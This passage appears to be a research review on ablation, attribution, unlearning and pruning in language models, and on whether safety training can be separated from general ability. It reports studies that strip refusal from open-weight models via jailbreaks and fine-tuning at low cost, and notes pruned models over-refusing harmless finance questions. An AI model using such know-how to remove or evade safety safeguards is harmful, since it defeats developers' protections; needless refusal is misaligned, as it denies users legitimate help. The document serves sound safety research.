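−w × g.

If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is −0.2, deleting the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1. Summing these estimates over an attention head's weights gives an estimate for the whole head. This method, called first-order attribution, covers every component after computing the gradients once. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each by ablation would take 1,024 separate evaluations.

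As with GradSim, the formula holds only for small changes, and zero can be far from a weight's current value.

### When one part can stand in for another

Even a real ablation can be misleading, because a model can compensate for the missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, comparing two measures of how much a layer matters for the model's preferred next token. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that token's logit. The total effect is how much the logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

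For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more, and some later MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. These changes partially compensated for the ablation, and they happened immediately, without retraining.

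A small example shows how this defeats both gradients and single ablations. Suppose that heads A and B each send a signal of 1, and that a later layer needs a total signal of only 1 to do some task perfectly. The model's score is

10 × the smaller of (A + B) and 1.

| Heads switched off | Actual score | Damage predicted by gradients | Damage predicted by adding single ablations | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
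| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The gradients are zero because the signal is already stronger than it needs to be, so slightly weakening head A or head B makes no difference. Ablating one head at a time also misses the problem, because the other head is enough on its own. Single-gene knockouts miss synthetic lethality for the same reason, since the cell survives losing either gene but not both. A developer who relied on either test would wrongly conclude that removing both heads is safe.

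Single ablations can also overstate a head's importance, because of the spoofing that Li and Janson measured.

### Learning from many random ablations

One remedy is to switch off many components at once, in many random combinations, and fit a model to the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR (component attribution via regression). For each input, it gives every component a score and predicts

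model's output ≈ a constant + the sum of the scores of the components that are still on.

In the two-head example, suppose a researcher tries all four combinations equally often. The average score is 10 when A is on and 5 when it is off, so the regression gives A a coefficient of 5, and B the same. These coefficients correctly indicate that both heads matter. But the constant is 2.5, so the formula predicts 12.5 with both heads on, 7.5 with one and 2.5 with neither, when the actual scores are 10, 10 and 0. The predictions are wrong because the formula adds a fixed amount for each head, which can't represent that either head alone is enough for the full score.

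Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers with between 2,306 and 82,944 components. They ran 50,000 to 200,000 random ablations per classifier, fitted the scores, and then predicted the results of new random ablations. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual outputs:

| Classifier | Components switched off | Weight times gradient | Sum of single ablations | COAR |
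|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | 5% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

COAR predicted best in every test, and first-order attribution was always the worst of the three methods. All three did worse when more components were ablated. For each classifier, Shah and colleagues fitted COAR using the smaller share of ablated components, so part of its decline comes from predicting larger ablations than it was fitted on. In a real removal, a developer picks components because they matter for one behavior, and such components may interact more than randomly chosen ones do.

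*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* applies the same idea to attention heads. Its regression assumes that only a few heads matter for a task, which cuts the number of ablations to between 100 and 400 but makes the results somewhat less reliable. With 100 ablations on grade-school math problems, the method found on average only one of the two heads that single ablations ranked highest. The researchers used it to find heads that a task needs, but a developer could fit the same kind of regression to scores on the tasks that the removal should leave intact.

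Adding up the effects of individual removals gives poor predictions once too much is removed. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers switched off more and more of the attention heads with the most extreme importance scores. Switching off a few made the model slightly more accurate, so extrapolating from those would have predicted further improvement. Instead, accuracy collapsed past a certain number of heads, which differed between tasks. When the researchers switched off random heads, accuracy declined gradually.

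### Hub heads

Some heads matter for so many tasks that removing any one of these heads would ruin the model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* calls them universal heads. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, after switching off a single head. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

| Model | Head | Math | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
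|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layer 1, head 29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −8.4 | −23.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Layer 0, head 27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

By contrast, switching off the five heads most important for math in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. The drop was small partly because the researchers had first excluded universal heads, which matter for almost every task and which the regression sometimes selected too. A developer could do the same, but would need to test more than the target behavior, because that test alone doesn't distinguish universal heads from heads specific to the behavior.

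Without head 29 in layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B seems to have lost something it needs to write coherent answers of any kind, so the large drops in math and code don't necessarily mean that it lost those abilities. On math problems, it often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one set of coding problems, it kept writing a function that checks for prime numbers, whatever the question was.

All the universal heads were in the first two layers. At least one of them, head 31 in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Both properties can be observed without switching off any heads, so they might help predict which heads are hubs, but many early heads are harmless to remove.

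A small experiment in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) shows that a researcher can easily pick an important early head by accident. Switching off one chosen head lowered a model's accuracy on math problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. As a control, the researchers switched off three random heads from early layers, one at a time. Two made almost no difference, but the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The researchers drew no conclusion about the chosen head, because three random heads are too few for a comparison and the model may only have lost the ability to format its answers.

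Different methods can also find different hubs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of components that a model relies on for particular tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads, in layers 4, 9 and 15, belonged to the circuits for all six tasks tested. The head in layer 4 directed 76% of its attention to the start of the text. The ablation study found three different universal heads in a model of the same name, all in layers 0 and 1. The tasks and methods differed, so a list of hubs from one study does not reliably predict what another removal will damage.

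### Removing a whole capability

Differences in how widely a model shares its components may explain why some capabilities are much harder to remove cleanly than others. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, removed 24 capabilities from Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time. Their method trains a small change to the weights until the model gives right and wrong answers about the same probability. A penalty discourages the change from affecting ordinary text. These are some of the results:

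| Capability removed | Accuracy on it, before and after | Perplexity on general text | Average score on all 24 capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.12 | 0.497 |
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Translation | 82.5% → 57.5% | 11.05 | 0.513 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.21 | 0.480 |
| Common sense reasoning | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 17.18 | 0.426 |
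| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |

Translation and language generation are a good comparison because accuracy on each fell by a similar amount when it was removed. Removing translation left perplexity unchanged, while removing language generation more than quadrupled it. Fu and colleagues suggest that generating text relies on broad, shared circuitry. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and didn't measure the sharing beforehand. Perplexity directly measures how well a model predicts text, so some of the increase may come from successfully removing language generation itself.

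The two measures of damage, average score and perplexity, rank the capabilities differently. Removing common sense reasoning lowered the average score more than removing language generation did, but barely changed perplexity. Each accuracy figure comes from only a few dozen questions, so small differences mean little.

Fu and colleagues also used other methods to choose the ten components most important for a capability, and then added noise to those components. On the task of picking the name that finishes a sentence, adding noise to the components chosen by causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity from 11.1 to 104. Adding noise to those chosen by first-order attribution on activations lowered accuracy by 30 points and raised perplexity to 19.7. SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. Only SCALPEL trained its change to protect general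 text, so the comparison isn't a clean test of where to intervene. It does show that components can be important for a capability and still be a bad place to remove it.

### Difficulty of forgetting

A removal can be difficult in two ways. The model may keep the unwanted knowledge despite unlearning, or it may lose the knowledge along with much else. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, propose a score that mainly predicts the first. They begin with unlearning experiments that identify some examples the model forgets easily and some that it tends to keep. They then find the circuit that the original model uses for each group. For a new example, let E be the similarity between its circuit and the easy one, and H its similarity to the hard one. The difficulty score is

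(1 − E) ÷ ((1 − E) + (1 − H)).

If E is 0.8 and H is 0.4, the score is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the example should be fairly easy to forget. Easy examples tended to use connections in the early and middle layers, and hard ones used more connections near the output.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to build easy and hard forget sets about invented authors, then ran four unlearning methods with the same settings on each set. The table shows the averages. The last column, calculated from the others, is the points lost on the retain set per point of forgetting.

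| Forget set | Forgetting | Retain set | General knowledge | Retain points lost per point of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 | – |
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 0.29 |
| Default | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 0.35 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 | 0.69 |

Compared with the default set, the hard set reduced forgetting by 14.1 points but reduced performance on the retain set by only 2.4. The score therefore predicts resistance to forgetting much better than it predicts collateral damage. But a developer who wanted the same amount of forgetting would have to apply stronger unlearning to the hard set, and would probably do more damage. The last column suggests about twice as much damage, but it is only a rough guide because it assumes that all three sets start from the same scores.

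The unlearning method again mattered more than the forget set. On the default set, the retain score was 78.3 with one method and 56.0 with another. The difficulty score also has a correlation of −0.27 with an older score, which measures how much an example's probability shifts after a small change to the weights. Examples that are hard by one score are therefore, if anything, slightly easier by the other, so at least one score must measure something other than general difficulty.

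Scoring a new example doesn't require an unlearning run on it, but earlier runs are needed to define "easy" and "hard". The test may be partly circular, because the hard set could include some of the examples that resisted unlearning in those runs and were used to define the hard circuit.

### Forecasts and trial runs

Whether an ablation test predicts damage depends on how the developer plans to remove the behavior. A developer who plans to delete an attention head can switch it off, test the model to measure the damage directly, and switch the head back on, so no predictor is needed. The same applies to pruning any chosen set of weights, including those behind harmful responses.

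Developers can use ablation tests to forecast the effect of a removal that nobody has tried. First-order attribution and COAR both produce such forecasts for new combinations of components, and COAR's are fairly accurate for random combinations in image classifiers. Causal tracing, at least when used to choose which layer to edit, is almost no help in predicting damage to similar facts.

Unlearning by further training is the hardest case to predict, because it changes weights rather than switching components off. None of these experiments used ablations to forecast its collateral damage. Lee and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that a map of the target behavior would help much, since training can make a model unlearn facts by changing weights that never stored them. The damage should then depend on which weights the optimizer changes and which other abilities use them. A map of the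 components that other abilities need, especially the hubs, may be more useful, because a developer could keep the optimizer from changing them.

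## Whether safety training is separable from general ability

Safety training comes after a model has learned language, facts and mathematics. How much removing it would damage other capabilities depends partly on how entangled it is with that earlier learning.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether safety training is separable from general ability. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights and sharply reduced its harmful responses, with limited losses in other abilities.

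### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues studied five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each has a public base version, from before safety training, and an aligned version, from after it. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives the alignment update. The researchers split each matrix of this update into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how much of the change they account for. If the columns of U are the top k directions, then

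P = UUᵀ

projects any other change to the matrix onto those directions. Some defenses against harmful fine-tuning assume that this subspace encodes safety.

To test that assumption, they fine-tuned copies of each aligned model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful questions and answers. Each run produced a new update Δ. They kept only PΔ, the part inside the supposed safety subspace, and added it to the aligned model. They measured accuracy on grade-school math, or had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5. If the subspace were specific to safety, adding PΔ should reproduce much of the harm from harmful fine-tuning but little of the gain from math training. As controls, they used the same number of directions picked at random from the alignment update, and directions from a random matrix.

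The table shows what happened when they kept half of the directions:

| Model | Measure | Aligned model | Random half | Top half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Math | 47% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.78 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Math | 61% | 64% | 65% | 72% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Math | 74% | 74% | 76% | 81% |
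| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Math | 13% | 23% | 25% | 36% |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | Math | 20% | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.09 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

In every model, the top directions increased both math ability and harmfulness more than random directions did. The share of an update that fell inside the subspace was also about the same for math and harmful fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply those where any fine-tuning has the most effect.

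The results for harmfulness and math differ more than this suggests. In Llama-2 7B, the top half of the directions produced 52% of the full increase in harmfulness and the random half produced 21%, but for math the figures were 60% and 50%. In four of the five models, choosing the top directions made more difference to harmfulness than to math. The math differences are only a point or two, so the table is weak evidence for a safety subspace, but it isn't clear evidence against one.

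In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove harmfulness from models fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples by subtracting PΔ from the update. Math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions lowered math accuracy more than removing random ones did, for a similar reduction in harmfulness. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper's table for this experiment has the other experiment's caption, and the table's scores rise where the text describes a fall.

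Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out incoherence and blanket refusal as explanations for the drop in harmfulness. In the two models they checked, scores on the MMLU exam changed by no more than about a point, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests. The results were similar when they projected one layer at a time, and in a small model they had safety-trained with a different method.

Another test measured how much the updates from different kinds of training overlap. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning push a model's safety in opposite directions, so their updates should overlap strongly if there is a shared safety subspace. That pair never had the strongest overlap in any layer of any model. However, the math and harmful updates came from the same aligned model and training settings, which may be enough to make them similar. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts also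 did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the activations for math prompts.

The main weakness is that the alignment update changes much more than safety. It raised math accuracy from 5% to 20% in Llama-2 7B and from 21% to 47% in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, so we would expect its top directions to matter for math. To isolate safety, the researchers also trained base models only on safe answers, but this lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official aligned version. Training that improved safety so little may not reveal which directions matter for safety.

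### Pruning the weights behind harmful responses

Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights instead of directions. They collected 412 harmful requests with harmful answers and used first-order attribution to estimate how much less likely each answer would become if they deleted a given weight. They repeated this with ordinary instructions and answers, excluded any weight that mattered much for those, and set the remaining high-scoring weights to zero. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001% is about 80,000 weights.

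They tested the pruned models with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and how specific it was. These are results for two of the three main models:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness under a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
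| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Language and reasoning benchmarks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity on general text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Explaining why a request is harmful (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

The requests behind the first row come from the same collection the researchers used to choose the weights to prune. A harder test used new requests and also disabled the models' refusals, so that a low score couldn't come from refusing. On this test, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness from 0.67 to 0.35. The unpruned Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B scored about 0.65 on a similar test. After pruning, the 14B model scored 0.13, but the 32B model still scored 0.46. Under five other kinds of jailbreak, pruning reduced harmfulness by 32% to more than 99%.

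Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Deleting random weights of similar size, with the same number from each matrix, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmfulness less than deleting the top ones, and in Llama it also damaged instruction following more.

Some of the collateral damage did not show up on the benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of them before pruning and 70.1% after. Qwen2.5-14B still answered most of them, but apologized first in 73% of cases. This fits the evidence from editing and unlearning that damage is often worst on subjects close to the target, which general benchmarks rarely test.

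### Abilities that resist pruning

If this method could cleanly remove any ability, its success with harmful responses would reveal little about how models organize safety. Orgad and colleagues therefore tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, using answers to 1,000 trivia questions. They could not remove it cleanly. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful responses fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy.

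Comparing the removal of harmful responses with the removal of facts is informative, but the two targets aren't equivalent. A useful answer to a harmful request usually needs facts, whereas a trivia answer doesn't need the ability to write harmful instructions. Removing facts should therefore damage harmful responses more than removing harmful responses damages trivia answers. The same may be true of any specialized ability that relies on a general one, so harmful responses may not be unusually separable.

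The ability to recognize harm was also difficult to remove. The researchers asked models whether requests were harmful and tried to prune the weights behind correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at recognizing harm, factual accuracy and coherence declined together, and with more pruning all three collapsed. The researchers found no setting that removed only harm recognition, so they left that ability out of their comparison of abilities in Llama.

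Pruning reportedly worked better on Qwen2.5-14B, but there is reason to doubt this. After pruning, the model called 0% of harmful requests harmful. Its factual accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but its average on the language and reasoning benchmarks fell from 66% to 51%. The model had started to answer "no" to almost every question about harm, and at least one of those benchmarks also asks yes-or-no questions. Pruning may therefore have damaged its ability to answer "yes" more than its ability to recognize harm.

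### Separability over the course of training

Safety training itself seems to make harmful responses easier to separate. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, published copies of it from several stages of training. Orgad and colleagues pruned each copy by different amounts and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness that cost no more than five points of factual accuracy:

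| Training completed | Reduction under a jailbreak | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| Further pretraining | 46.4% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The last column matters most because pruning often makes a model refuse more. After supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent separability came from these extra refusals and disappeared once the researchers disabled them. After preference training, which teaches a model to favor better answers over worse ones, pruning also damaged the ability to write harmful answers. When the allowed loss was ten points instead of five, the reductions in the last column were 38.5%, 94.1% and 95.6%. These copies answered only 33–45% of the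 factual questions correctly before pruning, so even a five-point loss is noticeable.

Other models fit the pattern. With the same five-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness under a jailbreak by 92.2% in the aligned Llama-3.1-8B but by only 47.5% in its base version. With refusals disabled, it reduced harmfulness by only 12.2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. The reduction was 93.5% in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, but that model already refuses many harmful requests, probably because its pretraining data included examples of refusal.

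This evidence doesn't prove that safety training caused the separation, because each later copy of OLMo 3 had also had more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause. Model size also matters. Among aligned Qwen2.5 models, they found no separation at 1.5 billion parameters, separation that came with damage to general ability at 7 billion, and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

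If they are right, a developer can't measure separability once and assume it will last. Removing the same behavior could badly damage unrelated capabilities at one stage of training and leave them mostly intact at a later one.

### Weight overlap as a predictor

An obvious way to predict whether pruning one ability will damage another is to count the weights they share. Orgad and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 1,000 weights have 60 in common, the index is 60 ÷ 1,940, or about 0.03. They compared the weights for producing harmful responses, refusing, recognizing harm and explaining harm. Every pair had an index below 0.033.

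Pruning one ability nevertheless affected others:

- Pruning the weights for explaining harm in Qwen2.5-14B raised harmfulness under a jailbreak from 0.17 to 0.51.
- Reducing refusal lowered the quality of the same model's explanations from 5.0 to 3.7 with one set of weights and 2.4 with another. Some of the worse explanations were fluent nonsense, such as calling a request to pirate software harmful because the phrase was ambiguous.
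- Weights for harmful responses had almost no overlap with weights for trivia, but pruning the trivia weights still damaged harmful responses.

In Llama, two sets of weights that overlapped by 0.02% both reduced refusal and had similar effects on other behavior. A small overlap therefore doesn't show that two abilities are independent, or even distinct.

Removing one ability can damage another even when the overlap index for their most important weights is low. One ability may use the output of the other without sharing those weights, as when a harmful answer draws on facts. Each set also includes only the highest-scoring weights, so a weight that matters moderately for both abilities may appear in neither. A low index can still be far above chance. Two random sets, each with 0.001% of a model's weights, would have an index of about 0.000005, so an index of 0.01 is about 2,000 times what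 chance would produce. Finally, overlap is the same in both directions, but removing one ability often damages the other more than the reverse. The same problem limits subspace overlap as a predictor of refusal.

Which weights are identified as safety-related depends on the examples used to find them. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used ten sets of harmful requests to test four published methods for finding a model's "safety region". They could not reproduce one of the methods. For the attribution method that Orgad and colleagues adapted, the weights common to all ten regions made up only 28–46% of any one region. When the researchers excluded weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, the shared portion fell to 15–26%.

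This measure is strict, because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten regions. Still, the source of the examples clearly affected the overlap. With another of the methods, adding a tenth set of requests lowered the overlap by 3.3% when the set came from the same source as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it came from a different source. A developer could therefore get different overlap scores for the same model and two abilities just by using different examples.

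Pruning different sets of weights can still have similar effects. When Orgad and colleagues pruned weights chosen using only requests for malware, this also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, although the sets of weights for different kinds of harm overlapped only partly. A trial ablation would therefore predict the damage better than a count of shared weights.

### Refusing, recognizing and producing harm

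Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "safety". A model's abilities to recognize a harmful request, refuse it, and produce a harmful answer can change separately. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) treats alignment as a set of skills that can degrade independently during fine-tuning.

Recognizing harm and refusing involve different directions in a model's activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that pushing activations along a harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse harmless instructions while still representing them internally as harmless.

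Recognizing moral content and refusing requests also seem to arise at different stages of training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked the directions that distinguish moral from neutral text in OLMo 3. These were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, and later training changed them only once, rotating them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, so most of it must have formed in later training. OLMo 3 could still recognize moral content and make moral judgments after losing the ability to refuse. However, refusal in OLMo 3 depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while in Llama it seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

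Producing harmful text is also separate from recognizing and explaining harm. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models could usually still recognize harm and explain it, but they often refused to say so. When asked only whether a request was harmful, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B refused to answer 91% of the time, compared with 0% before pruning, so the researchers had to start the answer for it to test whether it could still recognize harm. A small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the models' ability to write harmful answers, which shows that the underlying knowledge had also survived. Some of the restored answers, however, had the form of harmful instructions but no useful content.

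Removing one kind of bad behavior doesn't reliably remove another. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Pruning the weights for harmful responses before this fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Pruning weights chosen specifically for emergent misalignment reduced it in every case tested, and the models still learned to give the bad advice. But in Qwen2.5-14B, one version of this pruning significantly lowered coding scores.

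Refusal may be the easiest safety behavior to separate from general ability, since researchers have removed it from open models with little measured loss of that ability, as in *SafeSeek* (2026). But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that finding localized components for refusal shows only that some refusal is modular, not that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

### How both findings can be true

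The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| | Ponkshe and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they removed | Part of what a model learned in a new round of fine-tuning | Weights in a finished model |
| Unit of removal | Directions that run through whole matrices | Scattered individual weights |
| What they tried to isolate | Learning that makes a model more or less safe | The ability to produce harmful answers |
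| Size of the main models | 1–7 billion parameters | 8–32 billion parameters |

Whether removal damages other abilities may depend most on whether it targets directions or individual weights. Projecting out a direction changes many weights at once, including those that math depends on, while pruning can delete one weight and leave its neighbors unchanged. The weights for harmful responses are also spread across the model. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning only those in the first half of the layers, or only those in the second half, did not have the full effect in any of the three models. Tens of thousands of scattered weights could be crucial for harmful answers without forming a subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues' method would find.

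That method also ranks directions by how much the weights or activations vary along them, which favors whatever the model uses most. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo 3 is among those with the least variation, so a search that starts with the highest-variation directions could easily miss it.

Model size could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Three of Ponkshe and colleagues' five models are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues found little or no clean separation in that family at 1.5 and 7 billion. Nobody seems to have run the subspace tests on the larger models, where pruning worked best.

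Ponkshe and colleagues reject the idea that a model has one stable linear subspace that encodes safety, contains little else and survives further fine-tuning. This is a narrower claim than saying safety can't be separated, and they accept that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusal in a particular model. Orgad and colleagues' results don't contradict their position.

These studies also don't show that safety training is easy to remove. Orgad and colleagues removed the ability to produce harmful output, which safety training is meant to suppress, and their pruned models became more cautious, sometimes excessively so. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered only the fine-tuning that came after safety training. Neither study removed everything that safety training had taught a model and then measured what else was lost.

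## What separability means for keeping or removing safety training

If refusal is largely separable from general ability, a model that has lost its safety training should still be good at everything else. This leads to a simple argument:

1. Anyone who can change a model's weights can remove a separable behavior at little cost to the model's other abilities.
2. Some safety behaviors are separable.
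3. Therefore, the prospect of losing ability won't deter people from removing those behaviors.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because a behavior counts as separable only if removing it causes little loss of ability. Removal could still take a lot of money or skill, since a behavior could be separable without anyone knowing how to remove it. In practice, money hasn't been much of an obstacle. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20.

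### What removing refusal costs

The best test of premise 2 is to remove refusal from many models and measure what else they lose. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *TamperBench* with 21 open models, using nine kinds of tampering and many settings for each. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A judge model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

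All 21 models scored above 0.74. Some were base models with little safety training to remove, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a lot, reached 0.88. In a smaller test, the 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.93, so size doesn't seem to protect a model. These results directly support the argument's conclusion, at least for refusal, whatever the mechanism behind refusal is.

Removing safety training does damage other capabilities if someone pushes it far enough. When Hossain and colleagues ignored the 10% limit and maximized harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% under one method. But anyone who wants a useful model can stop well before that.

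The 10% limit may also miss some damage, because it depends on 560 questions from one exam, MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues justify relying on this exam by noting that when its score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, math and coding usually fell too (in 79–89% of cases). But to rule out hidden damage, they would need to show that the other scores hold up whenever the MMLU-Pro score does. Earlier experiments on editing and pruning found that general benchmarks can miss losses close to the target.

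Hidden damage weakens the argument only if it affects a capability that the person removing the safety training wants. Someone who wants malware would care about worse code, but probably not about clumsier moral reasoning. The judge scored how convincing an answer was, not whether its instructions would work, so the harmfulness scores may overstate what the tampered models can do.

### Repairing the damage

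Even if removal did serious damage, further training might repair it. In one experiment from *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a version of Llama-2-7B with extra protection on harmful examples alone made it more harmful, but also raised its average score on four benchmarks from 45.1% to 53.7%. If the protection had reduced the model's ability, the fine-tuning may have undone that loss along with the protection.

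Complete collapse seems much harder to repair. Wang and colleagues took a model whose average benchmark score had dropped from 51.6% to 24.5% and trained it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples. Its score never rose above 25.8%, whether the examples were harmless, harmful or mixed. They tried this on only one collapsed model. Anyone who downloads a model can also keep the original, so if a copy collapses, they lose only the computing time they used on it.

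### Why downloadable weights matter most

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also filter requests and answers, inspect the data that customers use for fine-tuning, and replace the model if something goes wrong. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that such filters can't stop someone who has the weights from changing them. If the weights will be released, any protection has to be in the model beforehand.

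The developer is at a disadvantage because it has to commit to one defense first. As Zloczower and colleagues note, an attacker can then study the released model and decide how long to train it. A defense that survives a short test may fail a longer one. The problem is becoming more serious because, according to Hossain and colleagues, the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

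### Is losing safety just forgetting?

People who download a model can also remove its safety training by accident. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data with settings chosen to show the worst case.

According to one forum argument, models lose refusal through ordinary forgetting, because new training changes weights that refusal and other older abilities depend on. Researchers studying forgetting and safety have arrived at similar remedies, such as mixing in old training data or blocking updates that conflict with what the model should keep. If the argument is right, each group could use the other's methods.

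The evidence for this argument is thin. In a toy transformer trained on a new task, accuracy on an ordinary skill dropped below 90% within 20 steps, while refusal lasted for 210, 300 and 2,000 steps in three runs. When the new task used a different vocabulary, the ordinary skill declined just as fast, but refusal survived until the experiment ended in two of the three runs. A single process could affect the two at different speeds, but then the argument predicts little unless it also explains those speeds.

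The argument is plausible for accidental loss but less so for deliberate removal, where the new training directly rewards the opposite behavior. Jin and Ren found that the similarity between old and new material barely predicted what a model forgot. If safety erodes in the same way, developers will find it hard to tell in advance which harmless datasets could weaken it.

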